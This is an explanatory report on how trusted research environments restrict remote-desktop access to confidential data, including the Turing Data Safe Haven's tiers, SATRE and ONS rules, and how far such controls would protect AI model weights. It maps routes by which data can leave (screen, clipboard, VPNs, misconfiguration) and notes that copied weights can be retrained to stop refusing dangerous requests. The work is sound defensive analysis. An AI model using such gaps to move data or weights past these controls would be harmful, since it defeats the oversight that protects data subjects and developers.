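# Technical controls on remote desktop access to confidential research data, and how far they would protect AI model weights

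## How a remote desktop keeps data on the server

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data without receiving a copy. Statistical offices, health data services and universities run such systems, mostly for microdata (records about individual people, households or firms). Researchers usually enter through a remote desktop, which runs on a distant server and is operated from their own device. The records stay on the server, which sends the researcher a picture of the screen. AI developers have a comparable problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Outside researchers have reasons to study weights, but a developer that sends out a copy cannot take it back.

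Researchers can simply download less sensitive data once the identifying details have been removed. Bishop, Broeder and colleagues (2022), in *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data*, explain that this can make other data much less useful. A study of inequality depends on the extreme values that anonymisation tends to remove, and audio, video and location data can lose most of their use along with their identifying parts. In the early 2000s national statistical institutes began to build safe rooms where researchers could work on the detailed records. Many researchers had to travel a long way to reach one, which led to the development of remote access. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, describe remote access as the standard route to sensitive microdata across the world since 2003. That slightly overstates its use in Europe, where Bishop and colleagues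 count statistical institutes in five countries offering it by 2013, with separate organisations doing so in France and Germany. According to *What are Trusted Research Environments*, remote access has been the most common way to use Scotland's National Safe Haven since COVID-19 began.

### The window onto the data

Ritchie and Smith call a facility a "remote research data centre" if it gives researchers largely unlimited use of the records while the data holder keeps control of every practical function. The researcher has only a "window" onto the data. A thin client provides this window. It is a device or program that displays what a server computes and computes very little itself.

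When a researcher opens a table of hospital admissions through a remote desktop, a statistical program on the server reads the table from the server's storage and draws it on a virtual screen in the server's memory. The server compresses the parts of the picture that have changed, encrypts them and sends them to the researcher's device. The device decrypts and displays the image, and sends key presses and mouse movements back to the server. The file stays on the server, but the device receives anything legible on the screen.

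Ordinary office versions of remote desktop software also carry a shared clipboard, local disks and printers as extra channels alongside the screen image, because office workers find them useful. Pixel-only streaming is a remote desktop configured to send out only screen images and accept only keyboard and mouse input. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) notes that Microsoft's remote desktop service lets an operator set disk and clipboard sharing separately for each environment.

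The same idea appears in European Union law, which calls a TRE a "secure processing environment" and defines it as one whose provider can determine and supervise the display, storage, download and export of data. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2025), in *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*, developed that definition into requirements for health data. TEHDAS2, the European project behind the draft, has since published a final, non-binding specification.

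The Five Safes is a framework for judging whether the people, projects, data, settings and outputs are each safe. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research Environments* credits it to Britain's Office for National Statistics. The technical controls on a remote session belong mainly under "safe settings", and the review of results before release under "safe outputs".

### One session from login to logout

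A university researcher with an approved project, a user agreement and an account starts a session from a device. Under pixel-only streaming, the device needs little beyond a web browser, a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its security still matters because it displays the records and receives the password. Some operators therefore require a managed device, a computer whose software and settings are controlled by an institution rather than the user. The UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab* (2023), an application guide for a British TRE, rules out personal devices.

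The device then connects over a network, and the connection carries the network address it comes from. An IP allowlist accepts connections only from listed addresses. For this purpose, the UK Data Service asks each applicant for evidence of their office computer's address. The address belongs to a connection, which a whole office or campus often shares, so it does not identify the person at the keyboard.

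Every remote session must next pass through the gateway, an internet-facing server. In the design that Arenas and colleagues recommend for confidential data, only the gateway machines accept connections from outside the environment. The gateway requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which here means a password followed by a second proof of identity, such as a phone code or a hardware key. If both are correct, the gateway issues a session token, a temporary credential that the researcher's software presents with each later request so that the researcher stays logged in. The gateway therefore treats anyone who presents a valid token as the person who logged in.

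The gateway leads to the desktop itself, normally a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Virtual desktop infrastructure is the server system that supplies many of these desktops. Lehväslaiho and colleagues require a separate space for each project, cut off from other projects and the open internet. *Working with your virtual desktop*, a guide from the Finnish computing centre CSC, describes a desktop where researchers can open the Firefox browser but cannot reach any website. They can copy and paste between programs inside the desktop, but not from their own computers into it.

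The desktop reads the records from a data store. Arenas and colleagues divide the storage by purpose: a read-only volume for the original data, a scratch volume for the cleaned and transformed versions made during analysis, and an output volume for results such as figures for publication. The system regularly empties the scratch volume. Read-only access stops researchers from altering the original data, but they can still copy it to the scratch volume, and the copies may be just as confidential. Keeping the copies inside the environment protects them.

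Egress is any movement of data out of that environment. A researcher who wants to put a regression table in a paper must first submit it for an output check, in which people or software review the files. The system that holds the files during the check is often called an airlock. According to Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020), checkers work in two main ways. Some apply fixed rules, such as thresholds and rounding, which are easy to automate but tend to err on the side of refusal. Others judge each output against general principles. Arenas and colleagues would also give the reviewer the analysis script, since the reviewer cannot tell from a table alone how the researcher derived it. European law allows only anonymised, aggregate results from health data to leave, and the responsible health data authority must verify them first, as Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues explain in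 *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025).

The gateway should cancel the session token at logout. The device holds no copy of the data, and the server keeps a log of the session. Bishop and colleagues want the log to include session times, failures, and when each application started and ended. Lehväslaiho and colleagues add that every log must identify who acted and that operators must keep it for at least a year.

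### Six routes out

Information can leave this path in six places.

| Route | What could leave | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Anything a person can read, note down, photograph or record | Rules about the room and the device; pixel-only streaming leaves this route open, because the picture is the service |
| Clipboard | Text or files that a user copies on the remote desktop and pastes on the device | Clipboard sharing switched off at the server |
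| File transfer | Whole files, through a shared disk or a download function | Disk sharing and downloads switched off |
| Printing and USB | Paper copies, or files on a storage device | Printer and device sharing switched off |
| The desktop's own internet connection | Files sent by email or uploaded to a website | Network isolation of the desktop |
| Approved outputs | Results that contain or reveal individual records | Output check |

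Clipboard sharing, file transfer, printing and USB access all depend on extra channels in the remote desktop connection, so streaming only pixels removes them all. It doesn't block the desktop's own internet connection, which runs outward from the server and doesn't pass through the researcher's device. A desktop with the strictest streaming settings can still send a file to anyone if it can send email. LIDA's *Leeds Analytic Secure Environment for Research*, a TRE run by the University of Leeds, excludes copying and pasting, printing and local saving, as well as email and internet access. Researchers normally install statistical software from public sites, so the operator of an isolated environment has to maintain copies of those sites inside it.

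The screen is hard to secure because researchers must see the data to work on it this way. Arenas and colleagues call the use of a phone camera the "photographic hole", and their answer is a room where phones are banned and computers are locked to the desks. They think complete protection against programs that capture the screen automatically is impossible. Lehväslaiho and colleagues make the authorised user responsible for whatever the screen shows. They also warn that a cumbersome environment tempts people to take notes from the screen instead of requesting an export, so an added restriction can do harm.

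Ritchie and Smith are more confident. They concede that a researcher could identify someone by comparing the records on one screen with an internet search on another, but they argue that genuine research has a distinctive pattern of use, and that misuse is straightforward to detect and prove because the system records all activity. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a server log can show that a researcher opened one person's record forty times, but not that someone photographed the screen with a phone.

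### Four kinds of failure

These controls exist to prevent several different kinds of trouble, and much depends on which kind an operator has in mind.

*An outsider breaks in.* Someone with no right to enter gets past the login, for instance through a flaw in the gateway's software.

*Someone uses another person's account.* The password is valid, but a criminal may have stolen it or a colleague may have borrowed it to save time. The UK Data Service makes researchers agree in a contract not to share their passwords.

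*An authorised researcher is careless.* For example, the researcher leaves a screen unlocked on a shared corridor or submits a table in which one cell describes a single patient.

An authorised researcher might try to steal the data while using an approved account, device and location.

Arenas and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for a case between carelessness and theft, in which a well-meaning researcher finds the security measures tiresome and copies a dataset to a personal device to get on with the work. The act is deliberate, but the researcher means no harm, so it fits better with carelessness than with theft. The paper recommends making such workarounds inconvenient, even where a skilled user could get round the obstacle, because people who only want to save effort will mostly give up. This reasoning does not apply to thieves, and the paper treats hostile members of a research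 team as a significant risk only for the most sensitive data.

MFA and an IP allowlist restrict who can log in, but they don't limit what an authorized researcher can do afterward. Disabling the clipboard or checking outputs limits what anyone who has logged in can take out, whether they are the account holder or an impostor.

### Model weights

A developer trains an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until the model gives better answers. The finished weights are ordinary but large computer files. For example, 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, and can also train it further, for example until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers that keep their weights private therefore usually offer outsiders an interface that takes in text and returns text. This is enough for many studies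 of how a model behaves, but not for tracing the internal calculations behind an answer or measuring how much further training it takes to remove a safeguard, because such work involves reading or changing the numbers inside the model. TREs already have some contact with AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes them for hazardous biological data that would be used to train models, and Arenas and colleagues want experts to review a neural network trained on sensitive records before it leaves a TRE, because the network may reveal something about those records. In a remote session on a private model, the weights themselves would be the confidential data.

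## The Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven: controls that tighten with sensitivity

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, runs a TRE called the Data Safe Haven on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It publishes the code, the settings and much of the reasoning behind them. Arenas and colleagues, several of whom helped build the Data Safe Haven, argued that secrecy could not protect such a system, because a research institute has to tell its funders and the public what data it holds. The defences must therefore work against people who know exactly what they are. Scripts build a separate environment for each project and apply the controls for one of five tiers of sensitivity, from Tier 0 for public data to Tier 4 for data whose release could put someone in danger.

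### Pixel-only streaming is a setting

A remote display protocol sets the rules for how a server and a researcher's device exchange pictures and input. Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol is the best known. One connection can carry many separate channels, and everything beyond the screen image and the keyboard and mouse input is optional. A clipboard channel synchronizes the two computers' clipboards. A drive channel makes the device's own disk appear as a folder on the remote desktop. Other channels send documents to a local printer, or connect a USB stick as though it were plugged into the server. Administrators call these features redirection. "Pixel-only" therefore describes how an operator has set up a connection, because the same software can transfer whole files under different settings.

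Either end of the connection can refuse a channel, but only a refusal by the server protects the server's data. STIG Viewer's *The system will be configured to prevent users from sharing clipboard content* (2013), a page of security guidance for Windows servers, sets the clipboard block as a policy on the machine that hosts the sessions, which a researcher cannot change from a laptop. In April 2026, Microsoft turned drive and clipboard sharing off by default at the user's end. Users must now allow each one every time they connect, according to Ledger's *Unable to copy text or files onto the Admin Tool*, a software supplier's help page. This helps people whom a phishing email has tricked into connecting to a hostile server, but it doesn't stop a researcher from taking records out, because the researcher can allow the sharing.

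Researchers use the Data Safe Haven's remote desktop inside a web browser. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls*, the researcher opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and logs in with a username, a password and a phone call or app notification. The account is separate from the researcher's other accounts and works only for projects whose group the researcher belongs to.

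Apache Guacamole displays the desktop in the browser, according to SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*, the institute's assessment of its own system. Guacamole is open-source software that runs on the server side. It keeps a remote desktop connection to the virtual machine, converts what it receives into drawing instructions for the browser, and passes the researcher's typing back. The researcher's device never connects to the desktop directly, so it cannot share a disk or printer with it. Browsers also stop ordinary web pages from reading a computer's files unless the user selects them.

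Even in a browser, Guacamole can share clipboard contents and transfer files, so an operator has to turn these functions off to make a session pixel-only. The Turing leaves copy and paste on at its two lowest tiers. LSC-SDE, another secure data environment, disables the clipboard entirely for anyone who connects through Guacamole. The advantage of a browser gateway is that its settings sit on a server the institution runs, so researchers cannot override them from their devices.

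In 2019 the Data Safe Haven instead used Microsoft's own remote desktop web application. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deploy an SRE with Microsoft RDS* warns that version 4.2.0 would drop this application. The Institute last changed that version's documentation in May 2024. The newest release, 5.7.1, dates from February 2026.

Some data scientists prefer typing commands to using a desktop. Arenas and colleagues took this preference seriously because a desktop adds complexity and therefore risk. But secure shell (SSH), the usual way to open a command line on a remote computer, includes tools for copying files and can carry other services' traffic inside the same connection. They expected a written ban on these tools to lead to workaround breaches because the tools are so convenient. They believed that a shell without them, opened from managed devices on managed networks, would be about as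 safe as a remote desktop, but they did not consider the technology of 2019 reliable enough to recommend it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing security configuration* still forbids direct SSH connections, but researchers can use a command line on the institute's virtual machines, which they reach through the gateway.

### The tiers

Arenas and colleagues based the tiers on the British government's security classifications. Tier 0 is for public information. Tier 1 is for material that a team intends to publish, or could publish without embarrassment, but keeps private for now to stay ahead of competitors. Tier 2 is for personal records without names or other direct identifiers, if the people classifying them are strongly confident that nobody could identify the individuals. It also covers confidential business data whose release would do little damage. Tier 3 is for personal data in general,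 records without direct identifiers when confidence in their anonymity is weak, and commercially or politically sensitive information. Tier 4 is for data whose disclosure would seriously threaten someone's safety or health, and for secrets that powerful attackers are likely to want.

The expected adversary also changes with the tier. At Tier 2, the main dangers are a researcher who takes a shortcut and a mistaken belief that the data are anonymous. Tier 3 should withstand campaign groups, investigative journalists, competent individual hackers and most criminals. Only Tier 4 is meant to defend against a state or a highly capable crime group that has chosen its target.

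The tier applies to a planned piece of work rather than to a dataset, because two harmless datasets can identify people when combined. The lead researcher and a representative of the data's owner separately work through a flowchart to propose a tier. From Tier 2 upwards, an independent referee does the same, because the owner loses little if the tier is too strict and the researcher bears little of the risk if it is too lax. If they cannot agree and the project still goes ahead, the highest tier anyone proposed applies.

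At every tier researchers log in with MFA and work through the browser. The Alan Turing Institute sets the remaining controls as follows.

| Control | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted IP addresses | Any, by default | Networks that the institute or its partners manage | A few restricted networks, open only to known researchers |
| Internet access from the desktop | Yes | No | No |
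| User's device | Any | Any, including a personal one | Managed device with antivirus software and regular updates; user has no administrator rights |
| Physical space | Anywhere | Anywhere | A "medium security" space, which can be a home |
| Copy and paste to or from the device | Yes | No | No |
| File transfer to or from the device | Administrators only | No | No |
| Software packages | Any, straight from the internet | Everything in the main public Python and R collections, through a proxy or local copy | An agreed list from those collections |
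| Sign-off for new users and outside code | Lead researcher | Lead researcher | Lead researcher and referee |
| Sign-off for data entering or leaving | Lead researcher and data owner | Lead researcher, data owner and referee | Lead researcher, data owner and referee |

Nearly all the limits on egress start at Tier 2. Tier 3 adds limits on people, devices, places and code, but a researcher who has logged in faces the same blocks on clipboard use, file transfer and internet access as at Tier 2. This fits the adversaries each tier is designed for, since outsiders trying to break in become a serious concern at Tier 3. Moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 therefore adds fairly little protection against an approved researcher who has decided to steal data.

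The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers* describes only one technical control that the Data Safe Haven's code adds at Tier 3, a shorter list of packages. The Turing arranges the restricted networks, managed devices and secure spaces itself. Any organisation can download the code and deploy an environment labelled Tier 3, but it will not have the Turing's Tier 3 security until it also sets up the restricted networks and managed devices.

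"No internet access" also has an exception, because the firewall lets the desktops reach a short list of domains for software and virus-definition updates. The table applies to researchers, not to the system managers who run the service. These managers can relax or tighten most of the controls for a particular environment, and only they can reach the stored data from outside the environment.

Data enter and leave by a path separate from the remote desktop. The data owner receives a temporary upload token that works only from agreed addresses. It allows writing but not reading or downloading, so someone who intercepted it could not use it to see the data. To take results out, a researcher places them in an output folder, and a system manager downloads them once everyone has signed. The institute's self-assessment adds that a file a person cannot check by hand may leave only if it is going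 back to its owner.

Similar controls apply to software from Tier 2 upwards. If the team knows what it needs in advance, the operator installs the programs while the virtual machine still has internet access, before any data arrive, and then moves the machine into the environment. The move is permanent because Arenas and colleagues saw no reliable way to take a machine out again without bringing some of the data with it. The researcher puts later additions in a holding area, which they can write to but not return to, and someone reviews the software before it appears inside. The main concern is a malicious package in a public collection. Arenas and colleagues rated this risk as low and accepted the full collections at Tier 2, because a package with no route to the internet would struggle to send anything out.

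The rule against copying data out at Tier 2 is stricter now than in the 2019 design, which would have enforced it by policy only. Users would have ticked a box to accept the policy, and the clipboard would have kept working. The same paper described a working gateway that already blocked the clipboard from Tier 2 up, and the institute's current rules match the gateway. A tick-box reminds honest users of the rule, but they can still forget it when they are busy.

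The physical rule at Tier 3 is looser than "medium security space" suggests. It requires card access or some other limit on who comes in, and partitions or screen filters where strangers might see the display. A researcher's home or an office elsewhere can qualify if the researcher takes enough care that family or colleagues cannot see the screen. These measures stop other people from seeing the data but do not restrain the researcher. In the 2019 design, only the Tier 4 "high security" room, where phones were banned, was meant to prevent a researcher from deliberately removing data.

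The Data Safe Haven does not support Tier 4. The institute has never worked on a project at that level, has given the necessary controls only limited thought, and would turn such a project away. It expects that Tier 4 would require at least stronger restrictions on the room. The definition of Tier 4 depends partly on who is likely to attack, so model weights that a foreign state would make a determined effort to steal fall into this tier.

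### What an IP address proves

An IP allowlist blocks unlisted addresses before login, so most of the internet cannot reach the login page to guess a password or exploit a flaw in the gateway's software. The institute warns that a gateway without an allowlist attracts more attacks, many of them untargeted, and that even failed attacks can slow the service down.

At Tier 2, the address proves that a connection came through a network managed by the Turing or a partner. The institute says that researchers with no authorisation to use the Data Safe Haven can generally use these networks, and that people who are not researchers might be able to as well. Arenas and colleagues had in mind something like Eduroam, the wireless service that universities share with each other's staff and students. The address does not show that the user is in the building. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deploy a DSH SRE*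 notes that external users can reach the Tier 2 entry through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through the institute so that it arrives with the institute's address.

The address check still has some value. A criminal abroad with a stolen Data Safe Haven password would also need a way onto the network, and under the institute's settings a Tier 2 device must first have authenticated to the Turing's VPN. But a colleague in the same office who borrows an account would pass the check, as would malicious software on a laptop that has already joined the network. In both cases, protection depends entirely on the password and the second factor.

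The address is stronger evidence about the device at Tier 3, because the network behind it admits few machines. The deployment guide limits Tier 3 entry to Chromebooks, simple laptops that work mostly through a browser, set up by the institute's IT staff. The gateway does not inspect the laptop, so it could not detect an unmanaged machine that got onto that network. It relies on the network to keep such machines out, which is why a partner institution that wants Tier 3 access must show that it can restrict a network in the same way.

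In the 2019 design, the address also proved the researcher's location. Researchers could join a restricted network only from inside an approved space, no VPN led into it, and a managed laptop lost its access to Tier 3 as soon as it left the office. It is less clear whether the address still proves location. *Turing security configuration* still describes firewall rules that match particular research spaces, which is hard to reconcile with the permission to work from home. In its self-assessment, the institute reports that it applies no physical protection methods and that its terms of use ask people to take reasonable precautions. A Tier 3 address therefore probably now identifies a type of device, with the institute trusting researchers to work in a suitable room.

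An operator can make the list narrower than this. The self-assessment mentions limiting an environment to the fixed addresses of its individual users, at work or at home, and sometimes to the institute's own offices. An operator can also drop the list by entering "Internet" in the field for researchers' addresses, which has accepted that word since version 5.1.0, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of data-safe-haven* (2025).

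### The national specification

SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a British specification that operators can measure their systems against. More than 60 organisations contributed to it. Version 1.0.0 is dated October 2023, and an update, 1.1.0, is dated July 2025. The University of Dundee's *SATRE 2.0 sets new standard for secure data research collaboration* (2026) announced the current version on 14 July 2026 and reported that nearly half of the British organisations that give access to sensitive data through TREs have aligned with the specification. Organisations usually assess their own alignment, so it does not amount to certification.

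Version 2.0 mainly adds rules for research that spans several TREs, as DARE UK, the programme that funds the work, explains in *SATRE 2.0 is here*. The controls that matter for a remote desktop have changed little. The statements on the clipboard, outbound connections and penetration tests (attempts by hired experts to break in) have the same wording as in the 2023 text of SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security*. Each statement is mandatory, recommended or optional.

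| Control | SATRE 2.0 | Data Safe Haven at Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying out by clipboard | Mandatory ban | Off |
| Pasting text in | Operator may allow it | Off |
| Outbound internet | Mandatory block by default, with limited exceptions | Off, except for updates |
| MFA | Mandatory for all users | Required |
| Limits on network or location | Optional | Restricted networks |
| Physical protection | Optional | Medium security space |
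| Penetration tests | Recommended | External test of each major release of the code |

Pasting into a session cannot by itself remove a patient's record, as copying out can, but it can bring in unreviewed code or outside data that helps to identify someone. Many researchers write their analysis scripts on their own computers, so a ban on pasting in inconveniences them daily. SATRE leaves the choice to the operator, though not quite consistently. In a separate statement, it tells operators to prevent unauthorised movement of data "to a reasonable extent", and gives a block on pasting in as an example of a reasonable measure. It also acknowledges there that nobody can control every possibility, since a user may photograph the screen. Users can also always type text in, because they need a keyboard to work in the session.

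The Turing's developers seem to have found that people expected too much of the clipboard block. The release notes for version 5.5.0 (July 2025) list new documentation to inform users about "the limitations of clipboard control".

SATRE's treatment of testing is harder to defend. Pixel-only streaming depends entirely on settings, and a wrong setting can go unnoticed because a researcher who never tries to copy a file out won't discover that it is possible. SATRE requires operators to test changes before using them in a live system and to have a process for installing security updates, but it only recommends penetration tests, vulnerability scans and regular configuration checks. Version 2.0 moved the statement on penetration tests to a section on vulnerability management, as SATRE's *Conduct Penetration Testing* records, but did not make it mandatory. An operator can therefore meet every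 mandatory statement without ever having an outsider try to break in.

The Turing does better than the minimum, and it acknowledges where it falls short in a self-assessment that scores each statement of version 1.0.0 from 0 to 2. An outside firm carries out a thorough penetration test for every major release of the code, but on a purpose-built copy rather than the environments that hold real data. Among possible improvements, the institute listed making sure that fixes reach the live systems without waiting for the next release. It gave itself 0 for monitoring the network for misconfiguration. It had no automatic way to verify the configuration as a whole, and had not set up a manual process because that would take too long. Virtual machines received updates every week, but some other components did not update automatically, including the packaged software that runs the remote desktop. This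 last gap matters because the remote desktop gateway faces the internet, and a flaw there can let an attacker in without a password.

The assessment is partly out of date. It describes a system that staff deployed with PowerShell scripts, and the project has since moved to tools that build the infrastructure from a written definition, which makes it easier to see when a setting has drifted from that definition. At the time, the institute also kept no record of which individuals opened which data. Releases in late 2024 began to collect logs from the desktops, storage, users' home folders and firewall in one place. The December 2024 version also added a template for a security checklist. The Alan Turing Institute's *Security checklist* has staff test an environment by attempting what it should prevent. For example, they might log in as a user who does not belong to the project and confirm that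 the system requires a second factor and then shows that user nothing. This is a simple way to check how the environment actually behaves.

### Screenshots and watermarks

None of these controls apply to the image on the user's screen, but commercial virtual desktops offer two features that do. Screen-capture blocking makes the operating system on the user's device show a blank rectangle in place of the remote desktop's window in screenshots, recordings and video calls. Watermarking overlays the image with a faint code that identifies the session. It doesn't prevent copying, but it lets an institution trace a leaked image to an account, which may deter users who know about it. The watermark doesn't carry over to figures copied out by hand.

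Microsoft publishes a design for a secure research environment, which it first drew up for universities that handle American health records. Researchers enter through Azure Virtual Desktop. Microsoft prefers this to Azure Bastion, its other service for reaching virtual machines, partly because Virtual Desktop can "limit copy, paste, and screen captures". Capture blocking takes effect on the user's device, so it works only if the software there enforces it. An institution has some reason to expect that if it manages the device, but much less if people bring their own laptops.

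The Turing does not list capture blocking or watermarking at any tier. This is partly because users connect through a browser, and an ordinary web page cannot make the operating system block screenshots. Capture blocking generally needs a dedicated program on the user's device. SATRE recommends against requiring such programs where a TRE lets people connect from their own devices, because researchers should be able to connect with common applications. An operator therefore has to choose between easy access from any computer and some extra control over the screen. That control is limited, because anything a screen displays can be recorded from outside the session.

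Microsoft's design also makes it easy for an operator to undo the main protection to save money. To reduce the number of virtual machines, Microsoft suggests that an institution consider a VPN connection to support "local offline training" of models, but a VPN can carry more than screen images. The design also includes a manual review of exports, though Microsoft tells readers they can skip the approval step if they don't need it. Two institutions could therefore both say they had followed the design but have very different protection for their data.

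### What the controls cost researchers

*Sensitivity tiers* opens by stating that more security "inevitably decreases usability", which the institute gives as its reason for having tiers. Some of the inconveniences are small but constant. With the clipboard off, researchers have to type their login details for the environment because a password manager cannot fill them in. In discussing SSH, Arenas and colleagues worried that people who must repeatedly type a long passphrase will choose a weak one. Turning off the clipboard to protect the data inside the environment can therefore weaken the password that controls access to it.

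Researchers wait longer for software. A Tier 3 researcher must request any package not on the agreed list, and two people must approve any code from outside the package collections. If a program needs administrator rights, the researcher has to wait for a system manager. The 2019 paper allowed the Tier 2 copies of the public collections to lag up to six weeks behind the originals, to give others time to discover malicious updates. The paper acknowledged that this delay makes the collections less useful, since researchers tend to adopt new packages early, and that it can hold back security fixes. The institute now usually offers Tier 2 users a live proxy to the collections.

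Managed devices cause the most resentment. Arenas and colleagues called them one of the most controversial subjects in a research organisation, and wrote that scientists and developers defend their computers "with reasonable jealousy". A scientist who cannot install software may be unable to do other parts of the job. Arenas and colleagues therefore proposed that managed laptops come with plenty of research software and let users run code they had written themselves. They doubted it would ever make sense to give people a second computer just to connect to a secure environment, but the Turing later did this. It gives Chromebooks, which store no research data, to people who need the higher tiers. Each researcher keeps an unrestricted computer for everything else, and the institute pays for the extra laptop.

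Arenas and colleagues base this on their experience of running projects at the institute, without a survey or a count of how many people have broken the rules out of frustration. They regard the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 as the most significant in the scheme, for both productivity and risk, and they think that putting data in too high a tier makes breaches through workarounds more likely. Some researchers will decline to join a project with burdensome security, and others will keep the data somewhere else despite the rules. Arenas and colleagues accept moral responsibility for breaches by the second group, because an institution that wants people to use its secure environment has to build one they can tolerate working in.

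## Device and location rules in British and French statistical services

The Turing gives researchers its own Chromebooks for Tier 3 sessions. A national statistical service has a harder task, because its researchers work for many universities and institutes, and it owns neither their computers nor their networks. The British services make the researcher's employer responsible for both and have the researcher sign an agreement covering the remaining requirements. The French service supplies a terminal of its own design.

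### Employers' laptops in Britain

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a TRE called the Secure Research Service, which had 868 current projects in July 2026, according to ONS. More than 6,000 people hold the accreditation they need to use it. About 1,900 of them are active at any one time, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) by ADR UK, a programme that helps to fund the service.

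The owner of each dataset assigns it one of three levels, which partly determines where researchers may work. Researchers can open Level 1 data only in a Safe Room at an ONS office or in a SafePod or SafePoint, which are secure rooms and desks hosted by universities. Level 2 also allows access from the employer's offices, and Level 3 adds the researcher's home. If a project uses any Level 1 dataset, the whole project is treated as Level 1.

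Where a researcher can work also depends on the employer. Before the researcher can use the service from an office or from home, the employer must have signed an Assured Organisational Connectivity (AOC) agreement and met ONS's physical, governance and technical standards. If the data's level and the employer's agreement set different limits, the stricter one applies. For example, if the data are at Level 3 but the agreement covers only the employer's offices, the researcher has to go to the office.

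A researcher working from home must use an approved device from their employer, connect through the employer's VPN, and work only at the address given on a signed registration form. ONS forbids access from outside the United Kingdom in all circumstances.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, ONS did not usually permit home access, "because of data security concerns". When the pandemic closed the Safe Rooms, ONS began to approve home working case by case as an emergency measure, giving priority to research that mattered to the running of government. Researchers had to use their employer's machine and VPN, and sign an extended set of security procedures. That exception has since become Level 3, under much the same conditions. The University of Dundee's *Secure access to data* lists the benefits of AOC for researchers as no travel, no booking, access at any hour and no charge.

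The UK Data Service's SecureLab has similar rules but grants permission more narrowly. The service first decides whether a project is eligible for home working. Each team member who wants to work from home then submits a form for that project and waits for confirmation. A researcher with permission for one project would therefore breach the rules by opening a second project without permission, even on the same laptop in the same home.

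SecureLab users at home can connect either with a managed laptop that sends its SecureLab traffic through their employer's VPN, or by remotely operating their office computer and opening SecureLab on it. The second method sends the screen image of the data through two remote desktop connections, and the UK Data Service controls the settings of only one.

### What software enforces and what researchers promise

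Universities can build some of these rules into their systems. Under St George's, University of London's *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021), the IT department gives VPN access only to usernames on an authorised list, and only on encrypted laptops and PCs that the university issues and manages. It excludes models that are no longer supported. The University of York's *ONS research data access* likewise limits the service to university-managed devices on the university's network or VPN.

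ONS sees only the university's network address, so it relies on the university to keep unmanaged devices out, as the Turing relies on its partners. A university can do this by installing a digital certificate on each managed laptop and having the VPN refuse any device without one, but ONS cannot tell from the address whether a university does this or only tells its staff not to use personal laptops.

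The registered home address is even harder to check. The VPN hides the home connection from ONS. The university can see the connection's IP address, but this usually shows only the country and perhaps the town, and someone abroad can route traffic through Britain. ONS says that all access routes are subject to "continuous compliance monitoring", but does not explain what it monitors.

| Rule for working at home | How far technology can enforce it |
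|---|---|
| Only named researchers | Well: the university limits its VPN to listed accounts, and the TRE has its own login |
| Only managed, encrypted devices | Well, if the university's VPN checks the device; the TRE has to trust that it does |
| Traffic through the employer's network | Well: the TRE can refuse all other addresses |
| Within the United Kingdom | Partly: an IP address is evidence of the country, but a user can disguise it |
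| At the registered home address | Hardly at all |
| Private room, screen out of others' sight | Not at all |
| Secure home Wi-Fi | Hardly at all |
| No phone except for the login code | Not at all |

Many of the rules in a University of Plymouth policy, *Security and Usage Policy for the ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* (Paxton-Denny, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), fall into the lower half of this table. The policy requires researchers at home to work in a separate room from the rest of the household. Anyone who cannot do so must position the screen so that others cannot read it, with a privacy filter if necessary. Researchers must lock the screen whenever they leave the room, replace the default administrator name and password on their home Wi-Fi, and report a suspected breach within 24 hours. They sign a declaration that makes them personally liable.

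Some of these rules protect more than others. The VPN already encrypts the session, so poor Wi-Fi security exposes little of it directly. The greater danger is that another device on the home network attacks the laptop. Disk encryption matters less than the position of the screen. The records stay on the server, so if someone steals the laptop, encryption mainly protects saved login details and any stray screenshots.

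Even the device rule is hard for some researchers to follow. At Plymouth, some accredited researchers do not normally qualify for a university-managed device and have to request an exemption. If a university handles these requests slowly, its researchers have a reason to look for a way around the rule.

Sammie Ife and Siôn Clarke of the UK Data Service describe similar limits at SecureLab in *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data* (2025). They say that technical checks on a home worker's computer and network "may be required, depending on the dataset". For the remaining datasets, the service relies on the form and the employer's management of the device. They also list a new device, IP address, office or team member as a change of circumstances, which suggests that the service depends on researchers to keep its records current.

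Penalties give the promises some force. They range from retraining and suspension to loss of research funding, civil proceedings and prosecution, which can end in a fine or imprisonment. Most researchers would not risk their careers to avoid a train journey. But a penalty deters only people who think they might be caught, and the UK Data Service has no obvious way to learn that somebody else was in the room.

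### The phone at the desk

ONS bans mobile phones and other devices during a session, except to receive login codes. At Plymouth, Paxton-Denny and colleagues allow this exception only at the start of the session.

The exception is a side effect of MFA. Until early 2023, researchers logged in to the Secure Research Service with only a username and password. ONS's *Important Changes to SRS Log-In Screen* announced a phased move to MFA and asked researchers to check that their registered mobile numbers were correct. The change made stolen passwords less useful, but it also gave every researcher a legitimate reason to have a phone, and therefore a camera, at their desk. The Data Safe Haven has the same problem because it also sends its second factor to a phone.

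The exception does little to weaken security at home, where the researcher's phone would be anyway and nobody is there to see whether it is put away after login. It weakens security more in a Safe Room, where staff could otherwise collect phones at the door. ONS applies the same exception to all its access routes, so it gives up a strict ban even where it could most easily enforce one.

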